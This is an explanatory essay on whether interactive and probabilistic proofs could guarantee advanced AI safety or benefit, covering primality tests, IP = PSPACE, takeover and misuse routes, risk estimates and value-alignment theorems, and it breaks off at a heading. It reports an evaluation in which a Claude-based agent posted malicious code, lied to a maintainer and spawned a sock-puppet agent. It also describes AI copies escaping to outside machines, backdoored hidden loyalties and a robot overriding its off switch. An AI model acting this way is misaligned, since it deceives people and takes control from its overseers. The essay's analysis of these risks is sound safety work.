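# Can probabilistic proofs show that advanced AI will benefit humans?

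## What a probabilistic proof is and what it would have to show here

The question of whether probabilistic proofs can show that advanced AI will benefit humans goes back to Carlson's 2021 paper. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* pointed out that nobody has such a proof and proposed probabilistic methods as the basic way to get one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Proving anything about such a system is difficult because the system itself, or another like it, may be best able to produce the proof. People have no reason to trust that proof without checking it, and they may be unable to redo the work.

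Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s, in settings unrelated to AI. They call the powerful, untrusted party the prover, and the weaker, trusted party that checks its claims the verifier. In an interactive proof, the verifier asks the prover random questions, then accepts or rejects the claim. "Probabilistic proof" is a broader term for any procedure in which random checks make a verifier almost certain of something.

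Carlson borrows an illustration from a textbook by Sanjeev Arora and Boaz Barak. The verifier cannot tell red from green, and the prover claims that two otherwise identical wallets differ in colour. The verifier takes one wallet in each hand, puts both behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks whether she swapped. A prover who sees the colours always answers correctly. If the wallets are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time. A bluffing prover has less than one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row.

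The completeness of a procedure like this is the probability that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim, which is 1 in the wallet game. Its soundness error is the largest probability with which the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does, and it is 1/2 for one round of the game. If one round has soundness error s, and the verifier plays k rounds with fresh coin tosses and accepts only when the prover passes them all, the error falls to s^k.

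Probabilistic proofs are appealing for AI safety because the bound holds whatever the prover does. However clever the prover is, the bound applies, so it covers a superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work) as well as a person. But it still depends on assumptions about the set-up. For example, a mirror behind the verifier would invalidate the wallet game, however many times the game was repeated.

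### A worked example: is 561 prime?

Conrad's *Fermat's Test* states Fermat's little theorem: if a prime p does not divide a whole number a, then a^(p-1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. So if n does not divide a, and a^(n-1) leaves a remainder other than 1 when divided by n, then n is composite. This proves it without finding a factor. A remainder of 1, however, does not prove that n is prime. Conrad's example is 15, where 4^14 leaves remainder 1 although 15 = 3 × 5. But only four of the 14 possible bases a give remainder 1 for 15, so a base picked at random will usually show that 15 is composite.

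The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is harder to detect as composite. It passes Fermat's test to base 2, since 2^560 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. It also passes to every other base that shares no factor with it, so it passes for 320 of the 560 bases in all. Mathematicians call such composites Carmichael numbers. In *Primality Testing and the Miller-Rabin Algorithm*, Taylor lists 561 as the smallest and notes that there are infinitely many.

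The Miller–Rabin test shows that 561 is composite by checking how 2^560 reaches a remainder of 1 on division by 561. Because 560 = 16 × 35, one can compute 2^35 and then square the result four times, keeping only the remainder at each step.

| Power | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 2^35 | 263 |
| 2^70 | 166 |
| 2^140 | 67 |
| 2^280 | 1 |
| 2^560 | 1 |

The step from 67 to 1 settles the matter. If n is prime and x^2 leaves remainder 1, then n divides (x - 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product divides one of the factors, so x must leave remainder 1 or n - 1. Here x is 67, which is neither 1 nor 560. Hence 561 is composite. (In fact 66 × 68 = 8 × 561, and the two factors on the left give away the divisors 33 and 17.)

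Base 2 happened to work, but the procedure is a probabilistic proof because of a theorem that covers every composite above 4. Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, proved that at least three quarters of the possible bases expose any such number. One round with a random base therefore misses a composite with probability at most 1/4, and 50 rounds miss it with probability at most 4^-50, which is 2^-100, or about 8 in 10^31. A prime always passes. The test does much better than this bound on 561, where only 10 of the 560 bases fail to expose it. Rabin also reports a composite close to the limit, 652,969,351 = 271 × 811 × 2971, for which the share of exposing bases is 0.7513.

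That last number is also a Carmichael number. Only about one base in 190 exposes it under Fermat's test, so 50 random bases would still miss it about 77% of the time. How much repetition helps depends on the bound on the error in a single round, and that bound has to hold for the false claim most likely to pass, since a dishonest prover will pick that one.

In 1976 Gary Miller published a version of the test that used no randomness, but its correctness depended on a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Rabin kept Miller's arithmetic and chose the bases at random, so his test didn't need the hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis for the functions that matter here, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports computer checks that confirmed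 the proof, so Miller's test no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Accepting a small probability of error was therefore a convenience in testing primality, but nobody knows how to avoid it for most of what follows.

### Comparing polynomials at one random point

The other basic tool, which is simpler and more powerful than the primality test, checks whether two polynomials are different. All arithmetic is done with remainders on division by a prime p, so there are only p numbers, which form a field of p elements. If two polynomials in one variable are different and each has degree at most d, their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. The two polynomials therefore agree at no more than d of the p points, so there is a probability of at least 1 - d/p that evaluating them at a random point shows that they differ.

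With p = 101, for instance, x^2 and 3x - 2 agree only at x = 1 and x = 2, so checking one random point distinguishes them with probability 99/101. If p is near 2^61 and the degree is 100, two different polynomials agree at a random point with probability at most about 4 in 10^17. A similar bound holds for polynomials in many variables.

This is useful because logical formulas can be translated into polynomials. Two formulas in 100 yes-or-no variables may differ in just one of the 2^100 possible cases, and testing random cases would almost never find it. We can turn each formula into a polynomial by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, "a and b" as ab, "not a" as 1 - a, and "a or b" as a + b - ab. If the variables can then take any of the p values rather than just 0 and 1, formulas that differ in a single case become polynomials that differ at nearly all points, provided p is large compared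 with the degree.

### IP = PSPACE

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai arrived at a similar notion the same year. How much such proofs could establish was unclear until 1990, when Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way for a verifier to check the number of cases in which a given formula is true, even when it could never do the count itself. The smallest interesting instance fits in a few lines.

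The formula "x or y" is true in three of its four cases, and its polynomial is x + y - xy. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the count is four, and let p be 101.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x alone that comes from adding up the cases y = 0 and y = 1. The true answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4 and so has to send something else, say 2x + 1.
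2. The verifier picks x at random, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 15 there and the true one gives 8, so the prover now has to defend the number 15.
3. With x fixed at 7, the verifier asks for the polynomial in y. The true answer is 7 - 6y, with values at 0 and 1 that add up to 8. To reach 15 the prover sends, say, 7 + y.
4. The verifier picks y at random, say 20. The prover's polynomial gives 27. The verifier now puts x = 7 and y = 20 into the original polynomial, gets 89, and rejects.

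If the prover's initial claim is false, the prover has to keep sending false polynomials until the remaining claim is simple enough for the verifier to check alone. The prover avoids this only if the random number chosen in some round is a point where the false polynomial and the true one agree. In this example, the chance of that is at most 1/101 per round, or 2/101 over both rounds. With n variables and degree at most d in each, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most nd/p, and the verifier does n short checks and one evaluation instead of 2^n evaluations.

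In a 1992 paper, Adi Shamir extended the method from counting to formulas that alternate "there is" and "for every". The alternation can double the degree at each step, so the proof adds rounds that bring it back down. The result is the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a verifier of every true answer, with a small soundness error, while the verifier uses only a modest amount of time (time that grows as a polynomial in the length of the question). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, since the computer can try one line of play after another and reuse the same memory. The theorem also implies that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof of this kind.

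An interactive proof can do more than an ordinary written proof only if the verifier makes random choices. Otherwise, the prover could work out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over in writing.

The theorem is encouraging for AI, but it shows less than it seems to. PSPACE includes the question of whether a program with a fixed amount of memory will ever reach a certain forbidden state, which is much like a safety question. If someone can specify the program and the forbidden state exactly, a weak verifier could in principle check the answer given by a prover of any strength. But the theorem doesn't limit how much computation the honest prover needs. A program with m bits of memory has up to 2^m states, so for a large AI system an honest prover might need longer than the age of the universe. The protocol would still be sound, but its completeness would be useless in practice because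 the prover could not finish in time. The last step of the protocol also requires the formula itself, so the argument can fail when the claim depends on human judgement, which a verifier can consult but not write out.

### What the probability is about

An error bound such as 2^-100 is a probability over the verifier's coin tosses, while the claim being tested stays fixed. If the 50-round primality test is run 2^100 times, even on the same composite number, the expected number of wrong answers is at most one. Rabin immediately warned against concluding that a number which passes 50 rounds is prime with probability 1 - 2^-100, a reading he called "nonsensical since n is either prime or not". Carlson words the bound this way in one section and corrects the reading in the next, so the mistake is evidently easy to make. Beame's definition in *Randomized Algorithms* avoids it by requiring the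 error to stay below the bound for every input. Beame adds that an error of 2^-100 is effectively zero in practice, because a hardware fault is more likely.

Statements about a population of inputs are weaker. Someone who tests a system on 1,000 randomly drawn inputs and sees no failure learns something about how common failures are among inputs of that sort, but very little about an input chosen by an adversary. For example, the mathematics program Maple used to run the Miller–Rabin primality test with the same five bases every time (2, 3, 5, 7 and 11). This hardly ever fails on ordinary numbers, but in 1995 F. Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite number that Maple identified as prime.

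A person deciding whether to switch on an AI system needs a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The test's coin tosses alone do not determine it. If true claims always pass, the odds against a claim that has passed are at most the odds against it beforehand multiplied by the soundness error. Roughly one in 173 numbers of about 250 binary digits is prime, so the odds against a random one being prime are 172 to 1. If the number passes one Miller–Rabin round, the bound of 1/4 guarantees only that those odds are now at most 43 to 1, and someone relying on that bound alone should still think the number almost certainly composite. After 50 rounds, the odds against are at most about 1.4 in 10^28, so low that the initial odds no longer matter.

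So enough repetition makes the soundness error small enough for someone to be nearly certain of the claim, if their starting odds are not wildly extreme and they are sure of the set-up. The second condition is harder to meet. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance they wrote down the wrong claim keeps that 1% doubt however many rounds the prover passes.

### Correct, safe and beneficial

Choosing which claim to write down is a separate problem. Discussions of "provable" AI often conflate the claims that an output is correct, that a system is safe, and that a system benefits people.

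Checking that an output is correct is now the easy case, at least in mathematics. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the raw proof, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was the one in the community's shared library. These checks use no randomness, so they have no soundness error. But programs could not establish that the library's formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, so experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. That statement served as the proof's specification, which defines precisely the property to be proved, and people had to supply and read it.

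None of this shows whether Claude is safe, since the proof would be just as correct if a dangerous system had found it. Safety is a claim about everything a system might do in every situation it might meet, so no number of correct outputs can establish it. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes having the neural network write a program and a formal proof that the program meets its specification. People would then run the program instead of the network. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that this succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The proof has to cover only the program, not the network that wrote it, which is a real gain wherever people can specify what the program should do. Tegmark's team is trying this on the messaging app Signal. The approach helps less when a task requires general intelligence while it is being carried out.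 Carlson acknowledges this, remarking that a specialised AI may have provable limits, whereas an AGI is universal by definition.

That a system benefits people is a further claim, which neither of the others implies. Showing it means comparing how people fare with the system and without it, which requires a prediction of the system's effects on the world and some measure of how well people fare. A system that refuses every request might count as perfectly safe but would benefit nobody. A system that cures diseases but carries a small risk of catastrophe might benefit people, depending on how the two are weighed, without being safe. Specifications exist for mathematical outputs, and partial ones exist for safety, such as a list of forbidden states, but nobody has written one for benefit. Carlson's conclusion is about safety, and is that the methods are "necessary but not sufficient to ensure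 human safety". They are surely not sufficient, but Carlson's argument does not show that they are necessary, because it does not rule out other methods.

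## Routes to human extinction or subjugation that a guarantee would have to exclude

Nobody can yet specify what it would mean for an AI system to benefit people, but clear failures are easier to define. In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson proposes testing an AI system for each of the many paths to human extinction or subjugation that other writers have listed, but admits that the lists may be incomplete.

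The best known of these lists is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and that it might behave well until it was strong enough to stop behaving well. In 2016, Roman Yampolskiy sorted dangerous systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (someone's intention, a mistake, the environment or the system's own development). Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger later sorted possible catastrophes by how capable the AI was at the time. Much of this older work concerned a single, very powerful system.

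Writers now most often cite five routes. To exclude one of them, a proof would need a property to establish and a prover that can be questioned, and some routes have no obvious prover.

### A misaligned system takes power

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that the people it affects do not share. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, defined AI takeover in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. As Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

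The route begins in training, when developers reward a system for answers that score well. The system can learn to score well without acquiring the goals its developers intended. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made this point at the same event. The developer then gives many copies of the system wide access to its computers and sets them to work on its research. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario of Christiano's in which those copies gain effective control of the company and copy themselves to machines outside it. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government.

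Christiano illustrated the early steps with a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a task. It then lied to the person who maintained the code and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. However, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not bring about a loss of human control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, concealment and resisting shutdown.

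This route suits an interactive proof better than the others do. The system would be the prover, the people responsible for it would be the verifier, and the claim would be that the system will not act to gain power those people have not granted, in any situation it can meet. Nobody knows how to write "power that those people have not granted" as a formula. A developer could more easily specify that one step toward gaining such power never happens, for instance that the system's parameters never leave certain machines. Blocking that step is enough if there is no way around it, but there may be one, since the system might persuade an employee to carry the parameters out. The claim also has to cover groups of copies, because a copy that behaves safely alone might behave differently when thousands of others are sending it messages. A proof about a single copy therefore has to include those messages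 in the situations it can meet.

### One generation of AI discards the constraints of the last

Carlson was especially concerned with what happens after the first AGI. If AI systems design their own successors, new generations could appear within days or hours, too fast for people to intervene. Each generation has to build its constraints into a more capable successor. One generation may omit them by mistake, or because they interfere with another goal, and later generations then have no reason to restore them. Carlson imagines a generation that switches off its predecessors to stop "inferior" classes from wasting finite resources. People would presumably count as inferior too.

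Carlson proposes a chain of proofs. People check the first generation of systems, the first generation checks the second, and so on, with the newer system always as the prover and the older one as the verifier. The argument works by induction, so each system must be safe and must also refuse to build any successor that lacks this same two-part property. Carlson calls the result a "weak proof" because the field has no precise definition of safety.

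The total soundness error would stay negligible. With an error of at most 2^-100 per generation, the chance that any false claim is accepted in a million generations is at most about 8 in 10^25. The wording of the claims is a much bigger worry. If each generation restates the property for its successor, with an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that the first 100 generations all get it right is only about 37%. If each generation copies the wording exactly, any mistake that people made at the start persists through the whole chain.

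### AI helps someone cause mass death

One route starts with a person who wants to kill a great many people but lacks the skill. An AI system supplies the missing skill, and the attack spreads faster than anyone can respond. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, puts engineered pandemics under "malicious use", one of its four categories of catastrophic risk. That category also includes deliberately releasing an AI system to pursue harmful goals by itself.

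In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since a few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover.

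The RAND team examined three ways AI might cause human extinction. They judged nuclear weapons insufficient, because even the whole world stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying of this scenario, "we cannot rule out the possibility". The third way was to mass-produce gases that warm the climate far more strongly than carbon dioxide. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it.

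The team also concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Ruling out any one of these would be enough to prove that an AI system could not succeed, but a human accomplice can supply some of them, including the objective.

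Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND's study underrates what happens after a loss of control. An AI system that already ruled could order some people to kill others and take as long as it liked. I think this objection shows that the difficulty of the three scenarios should not reassure us, since much of that difficulty comes from people who can still resist. This is a good reason for a guarantee to focus on excluding loss of control, whatever means of killing might follow. The study also leaves out subjugation, because a subjugated humanity is not extinct.

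For misuse, the property would be that a system gives nobody substantial help towards mass killing, however they phrase the request. The developer or the system could act as prover. But even a perfect proof would cover only that system. An attacker could use a different one, or split the work into harmless-looking questions for several systems. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and an attacker can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. People want to know whether anyone anywhere can get enough help, and a proof about one system cannot establish that.

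### A small group uses AI to seize control

Anyone who seizes a country needs the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and engineers, and coups have failed because enough of these people refused. AI systems that can do their jobs would remove that obstacle. A group at the top of a government or an AI company would first secure control of the most capable systems, perhaps by having them secretly trained to obey the group. It would then use these systems to watch opponents, censor what people read, and run security and administration, after which people could no longer stop the group by refusing to cooperate.

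When people use AI systems to seize power, the systems may be doing just what their operators want. A proof of obedience would not prevent this, and it could even give the plotters more confidence that the systems will obey them. A guarantee would have to show that a system will not help anyone take power unlawfully and has no hidden loyalty. A hidden loyalty might affect the system's behavior only after it receives a secret phrase, so random questions would almost never reveal it, just as random tests would almost never detect the difference between two formulas that differ in one case out of 2^100.

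The developer is the natural prover, but it is also the party most suspected of planning to misuse the AI. An interactive proof can still work, because soundness means that even a dishonest prover is unlikely to convince the verifier of a false claim. But the verifier, perhaps a court or a foreign government, would also need to know that the system it examined is the one running, and that the developer has no other systems.

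### People hand over functions until they cannot recover them

The fifth route is a gradual loss of human influence over the systems that run society, which requires neither a hostile AI nor a malicious person. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could cause this loss and end in existential catastrophe. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and firms that hold back lose business to competitors. As the economy depends less on people's labour and the state depends less on their taxes, firms and governments have less reason to respond to people's needs. Officials and voters also come to rely on AI advice. Each loss of influence makes the next harder to resist, until people could not regain control even if they all wanted to.

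*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one scenario that ends with displaced workers unable to afford to survive. It classifies the risk as "multi-agent", with no single agent or event as its cause.

People might not let this happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, one of them from Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that accounts of this kind commonly assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Workers who lose their livelihoods can vote, strike and demand regulation, and they would do so early, while those things still worked. Whether that would be enough is uncertain. It depends on people recognising the danger before they lose their bargaining power, and on governments being willing to slow down even if others do not.

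To exclude this route, a proof would have to show that people keep the ability to change course. That is a property of a whole society, and there is no prover for it. Even if every AI system in the economy correctly proved, with negligible error, that it does what its user asks, people could still lose this ability, because firms and officials would be asking for the things that cause the loss. Carlson proposes that enforcing voluntary, non-fraudulent transactions would in principle solve every problem of value alignment, but this could fail to exclude the route, since each step of it can be voluntary and honest.

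### How likely people think these outcomes are

Estimates vary enormously, partly because they concern different events. Christiano gave the figures in the table in an interview that Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that he was speaking as a private citizen. Ali (2026) reports the estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Axios collected the estimates from Hinton, Yampolskiy, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

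The forecasts of AI progress come from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Above 10% |
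| Hinton | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Amodei | Catastrophic outcome | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Yampolskiy | Existential catastrophe from AI | Not stated | 99.99% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | Within a year | About 33% |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, giving AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
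| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |

Christiano puts the risk of takeover at "significantly more than" 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that would slow them. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, within the working lives of most people now starting a career. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". That seems right about the precise numbers, but several people who build these systems still put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger said Anthropic has no plan yet for solving the problem.

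Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture behind most of these estimates. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. They expect its effects to arrive slowly, because firms, laws and working habits have to change before a new method has much effect, and this gives people time to decide what AI may control. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends this view unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, is more dismissive, and argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that people invoke self-improvement to avoid the technical question.

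Later evidence has weakened Newport's second point. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that progress at Anthropic is about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on this estimate. The acceleration suggests that the discontinuity in Narayanan's qualification may have begun, though it does not show that superintelligence is near.

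These disagreements matter mainly for the routes that a proof leaves open, because for a claim it covers, a small enough soundness error would outweigh even Yampolskiy's starting odds. As an invented example, suppose the total risk is 10%, with one percentage point from takeover by each of five developers' systems and five points from routes with no single system to question. A perfect proof about one developer's system would reduce the total to 9%, and perfect proofs about all five would reduce it to 5%.

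## Why no method of value alignment has been proved sound

A method of value alignment is a procedure for producing an AI system that pursues the values of the people it affects. One example is training a system on people's ratings of its answers. A method is sound if every system it produces pursues those values, or if the probability of producing one that doesn't is small and known.

A proof of soundness has to establish that the method identifies the right goals, that the system adopts them, and that the system keeps them. Each can fail while the other two hold. A developer might write down exactly what people want and still get a system that pursues something else, because a different goal produced the same answers in training. A system with the right goals might lose them when it rewrites its own code. Researchers call choosing the right objective "outer alignment" and getting the system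 to implement it "inner alignment" (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*). If someone proved that a method picks the wrong goals once in a million attempts, and that its systems lose their goals once in a million, the method would still have no useful guarantee until someone also bounded how often its systems fail to adopt the goals.

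Nobody has proved all of this for any method. Researchers have proved results about parts of the problem, including impossibility theorems, which are easy to misread.

### Behaviour does not reveal what a person wants

A system that learns people's goals must infer them from what people do and say. People make mistakes, so the system has to work out both what a person wants and how those wants turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the wants as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation from -1 to 1. They represent how wants turn into actions as a planner, which takes a reward function and returns behaviour.

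Suppose someone can have cake or fruit after lunch and always takes cake. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three explanations.

| Explanation | Score for cake | Score for fruit | How the person chooses | What a helpful system would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | Cake |
| Perverse | -1 | 0 | Takes the lower score | Fruit |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the scores | Either |

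All three predict cake every day, so watching a thousand more lunches would not favour any of them. Asking the person doesn't help either, because saying "I like cake" is another action, and a perverse planner can account for it equally well. Any reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a planner that ignores the scores and always produces that behaviour.

A system that guesses wrong about what people value can lose a lot. If one snack is worth 1 point and another is worth -1, a system that doesn't know which is which may lose 2 points a day, compared with the best choice, by always serving the same one. Choosing by coin toss loses 1 point a day on average, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

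Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing, and proved that this doesn't help. Applying a planner to its reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. But the explanations in the table are hardly longer than that. The rational one needs only the behaviour and an instruction to score 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

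Reversing the sign of every score, and having the person seek low scores instead of high ones, also takes only a few extra instructions. So for every explanation, including the true one, there is another of almost the same length in which the person wants the opposite. The small differences in length depend on the programming language, and someone would need to know the true explanation already to design a language that favours it.

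Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer than the silly ones because human error is intricate, but this is a conjecture that has not been proved. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to encode many facts like this, and people disagree about which choices count as errors.

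People nevertheless manage to guess what others want, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is that everyone prefers one snack and usually chooses it. This rules out the perverse and indifferent explanations, so the system serves cake. But the assumption can be wrong, and the system would also serve cake to someone who often eats it while trying to give it up. Any proof that a method learns the right goals needs such an assumption, and no amount of behavioural data can confirm it.

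### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues developed a mathematical model of helping that included premises about people. In this assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot both score points according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot does best by finding out what the person wants and then helping. The researchers proved that the pair has an optimal joint strategy, which a single decision-maker under uncertainty could in principle compute. Russell calls the wider aim "provably beneficial AI".

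A later result concerns the off switch. Suppose the robot is considering an action that it thinks is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot that maximises the person's reward will therefore wait and leave the switch working.

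This depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 - 10e, so the robot does better by overriding the person if e is more than 40%.

The guarantee that assistance games offer relies on several assumptions, all of them open to objection:

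- The robot really does maximise the person's reward function. Nobody knows how to make a trained neural network do this, so the proof assumes that the system adopts the right goals.
- The robot has a correct model of how the person chooses. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, it cannot get this from observation alone.
- The robot's initial beliefs give some probability to the true reward function. Evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, so a robot that starts without the truth among its options may become certain of something false and stop deferring.
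- The person and the robot start with the same beliefs, and the future depends only on the present state. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, identifies both assumptions and remarks that shared beliefs are unlikely even between two people.
- There is only one person. When people want conflicting things, someone has to supply a rule for combining their wants.

Even when the model is right, the robot can have strange incentives if neither it nor the person sees everything. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less inclined to wait.

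Nayebi instead aims for corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the system or shut it down. The design replaces the single reward with five goals in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Nayebi proves that a perfect optimiser of these goals always waits for approval in a one-round game.

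A further theorem extends this to many rounds and allows for errors in learning and planning, but its conditions are very restrictive. Certain margins between the weights on the goals must each exceed 2Bγ/(1 - γ), where B is the largest total score available in one step and γ is the value of a reward one step ahead relative to the same reward now. Because B is made up of those weights, the weights can meet this condition only if γ is below 1/11, so the theorem covers only systems that hardly look ahead. For a given level of error, the theorem's bound on the probability of a violation also grows more than elevenfold with each further step.

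Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. A system can wait for approval every time and still do harm because the person approves bad plans, while another system can do good on balance even though it disables its off switch. To derive benefit from corrigibility, Nayebi assumes a vigilant person who switches the system off whenever its plan looks worse than shutting down. With a superintelligence, this result would help only if people could recognise bad plans that they could not have devised themselves.

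### The cost of agreeing on many values

Suppose that a person and an AI system sincerely want to agree about what is good, and can talk for as long as they like. In *Barriers and Pathways*, Nayebi calculates how much talking they need. There are N parties and M objectives, and the value of each objective depends on which of up to D states the world is in. The parties succeed if their estimates for every objective differ by at most ε, and they may fail with probability at most δ. Nayebi gives a procedure that always suffices, with a number of messages on the order of

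MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For two parties and one objective, this becomes D + 1/(ε²δ²). If a state of the world consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, D is 2^100. At a billion messages a second, the conversation would take about 40 trillion years. D appears in the formula because the parties start with different beliefs. Scott Aaronson had already shown that two parties who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. That is a million when ε and δ are both 0.01.

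But a better procedure might need far fewer messages than Nayebi's. Nayebi derives a much lower minimum that applies to every possible procedure. For some objectives, the parties must exchange on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, regardless of D. With two parties, a thousand objectives and ε = 0.01, this is about 27,000 bits, ignoring a constant factor, or a page or two of text.

This limit makes agreement infeasible only if there are astronomically many objectives or parties. The objectives in Nayebi's proof are also unrelated, whereas someone who learns that a friend hates cruelty to dogs can guess that the friend probably hates cruelty to cats too. The N² also looks too high. Nayebi derives it from an example in which each party holds a number and everyone needs to know the total. If they all send rounded numbers to one coordinator, who sends back the sum, the amount of communication grows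 only slightly faster than N.

Repeating an interactive proof makes its error shrink exponentially, but Nayebi's procedure needs a number of messages proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the probability of failure. Reducing δ to 2^-100 would take more than 2^200 messages. The procedure also assumes that the parties are honest, and a deceptive system could pretend to agree. Nayebi takes these results as a reason to give AI systems a small set of values, such as the five goals of the corrigibility design.

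### No algorithm can certify every AI system

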